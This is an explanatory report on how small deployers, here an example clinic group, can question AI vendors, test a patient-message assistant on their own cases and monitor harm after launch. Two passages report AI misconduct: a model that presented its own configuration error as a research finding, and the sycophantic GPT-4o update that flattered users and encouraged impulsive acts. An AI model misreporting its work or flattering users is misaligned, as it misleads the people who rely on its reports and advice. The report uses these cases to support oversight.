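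Suppliers also have a fair complaint about the cost of answering. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that many broad requests could be expensive for a supplier with many customers and could delay its replies to legitimate ones. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, but a simple calculation supports his concern. If 300 clinic groups each send a vendor 40 questions in their own words, the vendor has to write 12,000 answers. If 30 of the 40 questions are the same for every group, it can answer those once and write 3,000 others.

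Schnurr proposes sorting information by how sensitive it is and how much it depends on the customer. Suppliers would publish general facts, with the version they apply to. They would share test results and methods privately, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and let a regulator or a trusted third party examine the most sensitive material. Outside examination could especially help small deployers. An independent laboratory could confirm to the clinics that the developer had tested dose questions, without showing them the whole test, though the clinics would still need to know what the laboratory had checked.

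Shared documents can also spread the work among buyers. CHAI's *Health AI Nutrition Label Advances* presents the CHAI registry as a way for hospitals to find cards in one place and for vendors to speed up the early stages of a sale. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) suggests a standard summary of a product's risks for buyers. Sherman and Eisenberg work at Credo AI, which published five such profiles, including ones for Claude and Microsoft Copilot, using only public information and without the vendors' involvement. The profiles could therefore include facts that might embarrass a vendor, but not results from unpublished tests. A tick in their summary table means the developer has taken some measure against a risk, whether or not it works well.

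Joint purchasing could give clinic groups more bargaining power and save them work. Twenty groups buying together would bring the vendor 800,000 messages a month instead of 40,000, and they could share the cost of a lawyer and a tester. But they would have to agree on common terms, and if one group has many Portuguese-speaking patients, the others might still prefer a discount to a test in Portuguese.

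A clinic group negotiating alone should ask before it signs, while the vendor can still lose the sale. It should start with what the vendor can easily provide, such as the name of the model, a list of the record fields it reads and a month's notice before a new model is introduced. Test access is harder to provide, but the clinics should give up most other terms before that one, because their own test results can answer many of the questions a vendor won't.

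### When the answers don't help

Some suppliers reply to a detailed question with a standard statement. Proofpoint's *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* is a standard reply to banks that ask about the 2011 guidance. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, says it understands the requirements but that they don't apply to its products because it doesn't build financial models. That may well be right, but a bank could still want to know how often a filter wrongly blocks its customers' emails, and the reply doesn't answer that. The clinics can make such replies less likely by asking for a number or a document each time. They could also let the vendor answer "not measured", "measured but not shared" or "we don't know, but the developer might".

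The last of these will be common, because a vendor may be willing to help but lack the facts. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that when an agency buys through a reseller or another intermediary, the information it can get depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Schnurr describes the same difficulty under the AI Act. The company at the end of a supply chain may not know who all the earlier suppliers are, and a developer may not know that its model is in a high-risk product. He recommends that each company pass requests up the chain to the supplier it has a contract with.

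For the clinics, this would mean asking the vendor to forward their question to the developer in writing and to send back the reply unedited. A vendor that summarises the reply might turn "we tested 40 questions in Brazilian Portuguese" into "tested in Portuguese". The developer may still refuse to answer. Schnurr would generally limit the developer's legal duty to customers who have a direct contract with it for the high-risk system, and would let the developer rule out high-risk uses in its terms. The clinics should therefore ask early for the developer's acceptable use policy, the first item on OMB's list, to find out whether it permits medical use.

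If the developer doesn't answer, the vendor can also test its own product. It can have a nurse judge 200 Portuguese drafts without knowing what percentage of the training data is in Portuguese, and the result would be more useful to the clinics than that percentage.

Buyers can also waste good answers by requesting more than they have time to read. If the clinics send 120 questions to each of three vendors and spend ten minutes reading and checking each reply, the work will take 60 hours, and a busy manager may file the replies unread. Ten questions to each vendor would take five hours. The clinics can shorten the list by deciding in advance what they would do with each answer and deleting any question whose answer couldn't change what they buy, test or check. The dose question clearly belongs on the list. If the vendor reports wrong doses in 14 of 600 drafts, the clinics can lower their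 estimate from 24 wrong drafts a month to about 19 until they have results from their own messages.

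## Testing the system on the deployer's own cases

Suppose a vendor finds 14 wrong doses in 600 drafts written for other clinics' patients. To learn how the assistant handles their own patients, the clinics need a *local test*, which means running the system on the deployer's own cases, in its own workflow. Some developers' researchers see the same need. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described a gap between how models perform in controlled safety tests and how they behave once people use them. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind said that most evaluations examine the model in isolation.

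The clinics can test in five stages, starting with old messages, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, and ending with live ones. Before they start, they should write down which results would make them reject the assistant or restrict its use, because almost any result can look acceptable after two months of work on a trial.

### Old messages and blind judges

The first stage is to draw past messages at random. If a manager picks "typical" messages by hand, the sample will probably contain too many clear ones and too few like "same as last time but worse". A random sample gives failure rates for the mix of messages the clinics receive, which a vendor's test can't do. If the vendor has tuned the assistant on the clinics' old messages, the test should use more recent ones, because the assistant may do unusually well on messages it has seen.

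A random sample will contain few of the most dangerous cases, so the second stage is to collect those separately. Nurses, the complaints file and past incidents can supply some, and staff can write others, such as the 80-year-old's message that her chest is "tired". The clinics should run each message several times, since a model can answer the same one differently each time. They should also keep these results out of the overall failure rate, because staff chose the messages for being difficult. An assistant that misses 3 of 50 such messages doesn't necessarily miss 6% of all urgent ones.

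In the third stage, qualified people judge replies without knowing who wrote them. A nurse reads a patient's message and a reply from either the assistant or a colleague, then marks whether the dose is right and whether any necessary advice is missing. Hiding the source matters because a nurse who campaigned for the assistant may be more forgiving of it, and one who dreads it may be stricter. Colleagues' replies also give the clinics a baseline for the assistant's error rate. A 3% rate of wrong doses from the assistant is alarming if nurses get 0.5% wrong, but much less so if they get 4% wrong.

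AI drafts often have a recognisable style, so the clinics should remove signatures and use the same layout for every reply. Afterwards, they can ask the judges to guess who wrote each one. If most guesses are right, the judges weren't really blind. A second judge should mark some of the same replies, because frequent disagreement means the criteria are unclear.

Nurses should help write those criteria, too. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that developers often leave domain experts out of deciding what to measure, which results in misleading evaluations. For example, an engineer might pass a reply because every sentence in it is true, even if it leaves out advice a nurse would consider essential.

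### Live messages

In the fourth stage, the assistant processes live messages while staff work as usual and can't see its flags or drafts. This *silent run* reveals timing problems that tests on old messages miss. For example, an old record includes both a message sent at nine and a blood result that arrived at noon, but the live assistant has to sort the message at nine, without the result. The silent run also shows how many flags arrive on a Monday morning, what happens when the link to patient records fails, and whether a flag would have appeared before a nurse opened the message.

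Nurses already sort the messages, so the clinics can compare the nurses' decisions with the assistant's with little extra work. In a month, the nurses might mark nearly all of the 400 urgent messages. If the assistant flagged 80% of those, the clinics would know its catch rate to within about four percentage points. However, this comparison can't find urgent messages that the nurse and the assistant both missed. The clinics can find some of them by checking which patients went to an emergency department within three days of writing.

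The clinics can learn how staff respond to the output only in the fifth stage, when staff first see it. Nurses may open flagged messages sooner, or they may tire of false alarms and ignore them. They may also start to assume that unflagged messages are safe. At the workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that in medicine a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision, and recommended randomised trials that run for years. A clinic group can run a smaller version by switching the assistant on in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how long urgent messages wait with it on and off. During the trial, someone should still read every message on the day it arrives, so that a missed flag delays a patient's care by hours at most.

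The clinics also need to know what share of wrong doses the staff catch. They can measure this in rehearsals that staff have agreed to in advance, using invented patients and planted errors. Planting errors in replies to real patients would be too dangerous.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has compared tests with and without ordinary users in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan trips. Testers tried them at three levels: with prepared prompts, with deliberate attacks, and in *field tests*, where people used each application for its task under what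 NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions".

NIST (2025) published example scores out of 10 for three of the applications, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the prepared prompts and 2.80 in the field test. A television application scored lower on the prepared prompts (2.29) than in the field test (4.29). The field scores include users' opinions, but the ratings by NIST's annotators alone show the same pattern. One likely reason the two tests gave different results is that the prepared prompts were narrow. All eight for the meal planner were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, in some cases for a person with coeliac disease and in others served as raw as possible.

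Users of the meal planner also rated it as much less risky than the annotators did, at 2.03 against 3.56. The pilot had just 508 annotated conversations across all the applications and levels, so these differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason for the clinics not to rely on a survey of whether staff like the assistant. In 111 of 741 initial judgments, the annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules, so judges at the clinics will need a "can't tell" option and time to discuss the cases they mark that way.

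The clinics can borrow this design, but they can't look up a NIST rating for their assistant. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme does not certify products, though later rounds may let industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

### How many flags are right

Suppose the vendor tested the urgency flag on messages of which one in ten was urgent. The flag caught 80% of the urgent messages, a lower rate than the clinics have assumed so far, and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. The vendor can truthfully tell customers that about half of the flags are right. At the clinics, only one message in 100 is urgent, so a much smaller share of the flags would be right.

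| Out of 40,000 messages | If 10% are urgent | If 1% are urgent, as at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 4,000 | 400 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 3,200 | 320 |
| Urgent messages missed | 800 | 80 |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 3,600 | 3,960 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 7.5% |

The last row shows the share of flags that were correct. For the clinics, that is 320 ÷ (320 + 3,960), or about one correct flag in every 13. The flag is as accurate on each kind of message as it was in the vendor's test, but the clinics have fewer urgent messages for it to find and more ordinary ones for it to flag by mistake.

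Raising the catch rate would help little, because even if the flag caught all 400 urgent messages, only 9% of flags would be right. If the catch rate stayed the same but the flag wrongly marked 1% of ordinary messages instead of 10%, there would be 396 false flags and 45% of flags would be right. When urgent cases are rare, the clinics therefore need to measure the rate of false flags as carefully as the rate of missed cases.

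A flag that is wrong 12 times out of 13 may still be worth having. The 4,280 flagged messages are about 11% of the total but contain 80% of the urgent ones, so a nurse who starts with them will reach most urgent patients early. The unflagged messages include 80 urgent ones, about one in 450. Whether the flag helps overall depends on how soon staff read the unflagged messages, because they might have reached some of those 80 sooner without the assistant.

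### How many cases are enough

Suppose the judges read 300 drafts about doses and find no errors. The clinics still can't confidently rule out a true error rate of about 1%, because at exactly 1% the chance of seeing no errors in 300 drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases with no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 800 dose questions a month, a 1% error rate would mean eight wrong drafts a month before anyone checks them.

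A test that finds some errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If 9 of 300 drafts contain a wrong dose, the best estimate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.5%. For the clinics, that means about 12 to 44 drafts with a wrong dose each month.

Getting results for smaller groups takes far more messages. Only 5% of messages are in Portuguese, so the clinics would have to draw about 6,000 messages at random to get 300 in Portuguese. If urgent messages are as common in Portuguese as in other languages, the clinics receive only 20 urgent Portuguese messages a month and would need 15 months to collect 300.

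*Oversampling*, or deliberately drawing more cases from a small group, solves the first problem. The clinics can pick 300 Portuguese messages at random and another 300 from the rest. To calculate an overall error rate, they then have to weight each group by its real share of messages. If the assistant gets 6% of the Portuguese cases and 3% of the others wrong, a simple average of the two samples gives 4.5%, but the rate across all messages is about 3.2% because only 5% of them are in Portuguese. Oversampling can't increase the number of urgent Portuguese messages that exist, so the clinics would have to search several years of records, pool results with other clinics or write realistic examples.

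Missed urgent messages are the failures that take the most work to find. In the example above, 80 of them are among the 35,720 unflagged messages, and a nurse who read 1,000 of those at random would find about two. A much more efficient method is to start with messages that nurses or later events have shown to be urgent and check which of them the assistant flagged.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local test of a medical prediction model concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's health-record software included a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals used the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores for 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

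The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Epic's documentation gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold Michigan had adopted, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

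Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. It said the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and it recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught more of the sepsis cases and would probably have missed more than 67% of them. The threshold also has no effect on the AUC, which compares patients' scores directly.

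Epic also argued that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The researchers had described the model as finding only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. As 183 is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, both sides seem to have been describing the same result. The model produced alerts in roughly 6,900 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each additional patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long staff take to check an alert and what they would otherwise be doing, so each hospital has to work it out for itself.

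The two sides also counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The clinics could similarly disagree with their vendor about what counts as "urgent". If the vendor counts messages that a nurse answered within an hour and the clinics count patients who needed care that day, they will get different catch rates from the same messages.

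*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals in which the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, and its AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 were broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. Tuning and a better model seem to have corrected much of the original weakness, but every site had tuned the model, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

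The four sites still got quite different results. To compare them, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
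| Typical warning time before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Michigan and Emory had bought and tuned the same product, but if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues concluded that hospitals should test the model locally.

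The study also found that some patients met the definition of sepsis before they had a reliable score. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition in that window, as did 10% at Emory. A hospital could miss this problem if it tested the system on finished records, in which every patient has a blood count.

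Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so the team had to test the new version while staff were using it. The alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely. The clinics can avoid this problem by doing their silent run before nurses start relying on the flag.

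Better results from a new version don't help hospitals that still use the old one. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 study also didn't examine whether the alerts saved lives.

### Which hospitals test their models

Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. In a 2025 study led by Paige Nong and summarised by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 61% of hospitals with such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both than those that used models from outside developers. MedTech Dive reported that 79% of the hospitals in the study used models from their health-record vendor. Local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger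 health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

Newer federal figures look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 74% evaluated some for bias. These percentages include hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

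| Share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |

The 2023 figures are close to those in Nong's study, so much of the apparent jump from 61% to 82% probably comes from counting hospitals that test only some models. The smaller rise within the federal survey is better evidence of progress. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing than large, urban hospitals in health systems.

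In 2024, another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the question about accuracy, and 21% to the one about bias. Very few said they didn't test. Those that answered "don't know" may have tested their models without telling the person who filled in the survey, usually the head of IT, but a nurse who relies on a risk score would be no better placed to know its error rate. About half of the hospitals invited took part, and the published figures don't show how thorough the tests were, so a hospital that checked 50 records could have given the same "yes" as one that ran a year-long study.

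The survey covers models that produce predictions or risk scores, including tools like the clinics' urgency flag but not tools that draft replies. The clinic group buys its assistant and has no data scientists, so it is more like the hospitals that test least. Those hospitals have the most to learn from testing, because nobody on their staff saw how the model was built.

### Benchmark scores and real work

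Deployers can test models on their own work rather than simply choose the one with the best public benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested leading models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task.

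*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models' work measured up to the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

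*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later test that included the next versions of both models. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer who saw only the index would have known which models ranked highest, but not that their work fell short of that standard.

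These results apply to Epoch's work, and the same models could do better or worse on patient messages. With so few tasks, small differences between models' average scores mean little. In the October set of 11, scoring zero on a task it could have done perfectly lowers a model's average by about nine points. With only one attempt at each task, bad luck can look like a lack of ability. The clinics can avoid this by using more cases, which is easier for them because judging a short reply takes minutes.

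Averaging over requirements can also hide serious errors. A reply that is polite, clear, in the right language and about the right drug may meet nine of ten requirements and still give a fatal dose. The clinics should therefore treat some errors as an automatic failure.

Local tests can also justify using AI more. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The clinics might find that drafts about appointment times need only a quick check, which would leave nurses more time for replies about doses.

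### Cost, privacy and a one-week version

The main cost is qualified people's time. If judges spend three minutes on each of 300 drafts and 300 replies by colleagues, they need 30 hours, and having a second judge read one in five adds six more. The clinics also have to pay for a month of the assistant during the silent run, when it saves no work. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said that cost is a significant barrier to evaluation and that how much people learn often depends on how much they invest. Weidinger suggested looking for cheaper substitutes for expensive tests, but warned against measuring only what is easy to measure. For example, the clinics could count spelling mistakes in 10,000 drafts for almost no money, but they would learn very little about patients' safety.

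Privacy limits what clinics can test and where. Removing names from a message doesn't always hide who wrote it, since a patient may mention her rare disease and her husband's job. It is safest to test with old messages inside systems that already hold patient data, let only staff who normally see such messages judge them, and delete the copies afterwards. Someone responsible for privacy should confirm that the clinics may use the messages for testing.

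Several clinic groups can pool their results without sharing messages. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and combined only the results, so no patient's data moved between sites. If ten groups each tested 30 urgent messages in Portuguese, they would have 300 in total. They would need the same definition of "urgent", and they should compare their results before combining them, because the sepsis study shows how much sites can differ.

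A small deployer with one week and no statistician can still do a useful test:

1. On Monday, a manager and two nurses choose the two worst harms in their table, here a wrong dose and a missed urgent message, and agree on what counts as a failure.
2. On Tuesday, they search old messages for drug names and pick 100 dose questions at random from the results. They also collect 50 dangerous messages, including a few in Portuguese.
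3. On Wednesday, they run all 150 through a test account, and the dangerous ones three times each.
4. On Thursday and Friday, the nurses judge the 100 drafts mixed with 100 old replies by colleagues, which takes about ten hours of work in all, and list every dangerous message that the assistant failed to flag.

The search will miss messages in which patients write "the little white pill", so the nurses should add some of those by hand and count them separately. A week is also too short for a silent run, and the test can't show how staff will behave once they rely on the assistant.

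Even so, a test of this size can expose a bad product. If the assistant gets 10% of doses wrong, 100 drafts will almost certainly include several errors, and the clinics can refuse to use it for dose questions. If the nurses find no errors, the error rate could still be up to about 3% by the rule of three, or 24 wrong drafts a month. The clinics could then start a silent run, but they would not yet have grounds to send a dose reply without a nurse checking it against the patient's record.

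## Finding harm after launch and reporting it

Suppose the clinics' tests went well, and nurses now check every draft before sending it. In the third month after launch, the clinics send 40,000 replies, and 15 patients complain about replies that could have hurt them. That same month, nurses read a random sample of 2,000 messages and the replies sent to them, and judge that 12 of those replies could have harmed the patient. At that rate, about 240 of the month's replies could have caused harm, while a manager who counted only complaints might conclude that 15 went wrong.

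The 12 harmful replies are 0.6% of the sample, which suggests about 240 among all 40,000 messages. Because 12 is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be between about 120 and 420. If it is 240, patients complained about one harmful reply in 16. The count includes any reply that could have hurt someone, even vague advice about side effects, so it is much larger than the 6 wrong doses a month that the clinics had expected. Many of the 240 patients will have come to no harm.

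Patients have ordinary reasons for not complaining. Someone who gets a wrong answer often doesn't know it is wrong, and someone who gets worse may blame the illness. A patient who writes in her second language may not know how to complain, so complaints can be rarest in the groups the clinics worry about most.

### What each source of evidence misses

The clinics have no standard method for monitoring the assistant. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report describes such problems but doesn't prescribe a solution, so the clinics have to combine several imperfect sources.

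Complaints are a poor measure of how often harm occurs, but they can reveal rare, severe harm. If one of the assistant's replies each month contributes to a death, that reply has only a one in 20 chance of being among the 2,000 that nurses read. The chance that the patient's family will contact the clinic is much higher.

*Random review* is the best way to estimate how common a problem is, because it includes patients who never complained. But at three minutes a message, reading 2,000 takes 100 hours. Reading 500 would take 25 hours, but if the nurses found three harmful replies, the monthly total could be anywhere from about 50 to 700. The clinics could do a full review every three months and read a smaller sample of replies about doses in between. Reviewers also can't see what happened to the patient afterwards, and they may miss the same errors as the nurse who sent the reply.

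*Staff corrections* are easy to collect if the software saves both the AI draft and the reply as sent, but it is hard to tell which corrections matter. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials needed to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them. Researchers often measure edits by how much of the text changed, which doesn't show how serious the error was. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" deletes one character, while rewriting a greeting may change 30. A fall in edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that staff have stopped reading them closely.

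Asking staff why they made a correction would help. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed AI-drafted visit notes for four kinds of error: things wrongly included, things left out, invented content and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. The clinics could use the same form, but they shouldn't expect staff to complete it every time, because physicians in that two-month pilot assessed 356 of 7,545 notes.

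Optional rating buttons get few responses. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI system built into the health records of an academic medical centre, where staff could give each answer a thumbs up or down. They did so in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Registered nurses gave feedback at a much higher rate than others, while residents (doctors in training) used the system often but seldom rated it. A manager who looked only at the ratings would have learned much more about the nurses' views than the residents'.

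*Outcome records* show what happened to patients. The clinics can list those who went to an emergency department within three days of sending a message, then read the messages and replies. This can reveal urgent messages that both the assistant and the nurses missed. But some patients on the list went because a reply correctly told them to, and the list leaves out those who went to a hospital that doesn't share its records with the clinics. Harm from a wrong dose may also take months to appear.

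*Automated checks* can cover every message. A simple program could compare each dose in a draft with the patient's medication list and alert the nurse if they differ. It would miss errors in the list itself and drafts that leave out "come in today". A second language model could look for a wider range of problems, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that such judges may inherit biases from the models they are built on. It suggests they may be more suitable for picking out cases for clinicians to review than for deciding alone.

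People still find many problems that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could well be higher for the clinics, since a computer can detect a crashed service more easily than bad advice.

The clinics should also decide in advance who may switch the assistant off. At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged health systems to decide this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the system in one case, suspending it across a unit, and restarting it. At the clinics, any nurse could ignore a flag, the manager on duty could suspend the assistant, even on a Sunday, and the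 medical director could decide when it is safe to restart.

### Changes that nobody at the clinics made

A safe assistant may become unsafe within a few months, even if the clinics haven't changed any settings. The developer may update the model. The vendor may tighten a filter so that the assistant no longer drafts replies to messages about overdoses or, worse, no longer flags them. Someone may add a new leaflet on blood pressure without removing the old one from the collection that the assistant searches.

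New patients can also change the results. If the clinic group takes over a practice in a Portuguese-speaking neighbourhood, the share of messages in Portuguese might rise from 5% to 10%. With an error rate of 6% in Portuguese and 3% in other languages, the number of errors in Portuguese would double, but the overall error rate would rise only from 3.15% to 3.3%, which hardly anyone would notice on a chart. The clinics therefore need to track the number of errors for each language group as well as the overall rate.

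Staff also change their behaviour as they use these systems, and participants in the NIST workshops asked how to record this. A nurse who found three errors in a system's output in her first week and none in the next ten weeks may start to skim it, so that more errors reach patients.

Random review detects such changes slowly. If the nurses find 12 harmful replies in one sample of 2,000 and 18 in the next, the increase could easily be due to chance. Even a rise to 24 would not be conclusive, though it would be a good reason to investigate.

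### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too agreeable, a tendency the company calls sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

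The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's behaviour therefore changed three times in less than a week. A company that tested it on Friday would have had results for a version that was no longer in use by Tuesday.

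Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

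User ratings may have helped cause the problem as well as hide it. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The clinics could make a similar mistake if they judged replies by patient satisfaction. An anxious patient may be grateful to read that her chest pain is probably stress and would have no reason to complain until later.

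Customers, including employers whose staff used ChatGPT, learned little from the announcement. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It didn't mention agreeableness or list any known limitations. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI also published no new benchmark results. OpenAI later acknowledged that it hadn't announced the update proactively and that its notes contained too little information. It promised to explain the known limitations of future updates, even small ones.

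Neowin reported that the April update was not yet available through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach a model. A vendor whose message assistant used the API would therefore have avoided it. But OpenAI had put the March update into the API at once under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to add it to a dated version some weeks later. A vendor using the "latest" name would have received the new model without changing its own software. The clinics should therefore ask their vendor whether it uses a dated version.

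A developer may not know how to describe a change even if it wants to. In August 2024, OpenAI told customers that it would like to explain exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. In June 2025, its automated monitoring caught a problem with a new version of another model, o4-mini, because it was already counting content warnings and the new version set off more of them. OpenAI withdrew that version less than a week after releasing it.

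### Retesting after a change notice

If the clinics have negotiated 30 days' notice of changes to the assistant, they can test the new version before it reaches patients, reusing the 100 dose questions and 50 dangerous messages from their one-week test.

1. The clinics ask the vendor what changed and mark the harms in their table that the change could affect. A new model calls for the whole test, while a new leaflet may need only a few questions on its subject.
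2. They run the same messages through the old and new versions, with three attempts at each dangerous message. If the old version is no longer available, they use its saved results.
3. Nurses judge the drafts whose content differs, without knowing which version wrote them.
4. The manager compares the results message by message and applies limits that the clinics set beforehand. For example, they might refuse the update if the assistant now misses any dangerous message that it used to flag reliably.
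5. If the clinics accept the update, they review more live replies than usual for the first month.

Comparing individual messages matters because the new version can make new errors even if the total stays the same. Suppose each version gets 3 of the 100 doses wrong, but the new one makes its mistakes on questions that the old one answered correctly. Nurses who have learned where the old version fails may not expect the new mistakes. The clinics should also run the old version twice beforehand to see how much its drafts vary without an update.

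A test of 100 questions will reveal only large changes. It can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 5%, so the clinics need the extra review in the last step. They should replace some of the questions each year and avoid sharing them with the vendor, which might otherwise tune the assistant to pass the test.

Some changes will come without notice, so the clinics can run the 50 dangerous messages automatically every Monday and compare the flags with the previous week's. This takes almost no staff time unless the flags change, and a sudden difference gives the clinics something specific to ask the vendor about.

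### How far an incident report travels

Doctors write "qd" for once a day and "qid" for four times a day. Imagine that the assistant confuses the two and drafts a reply telling a patient to take her thyroid tablet four times a day. A nurse sends it, and a week later the patient phones with a racing heart.

Someone at the clinic first has to connect the phone call with the reply, which can be difficult. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Only 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is small, but the 35% may matter most because people can't report an error they haven't recognised.

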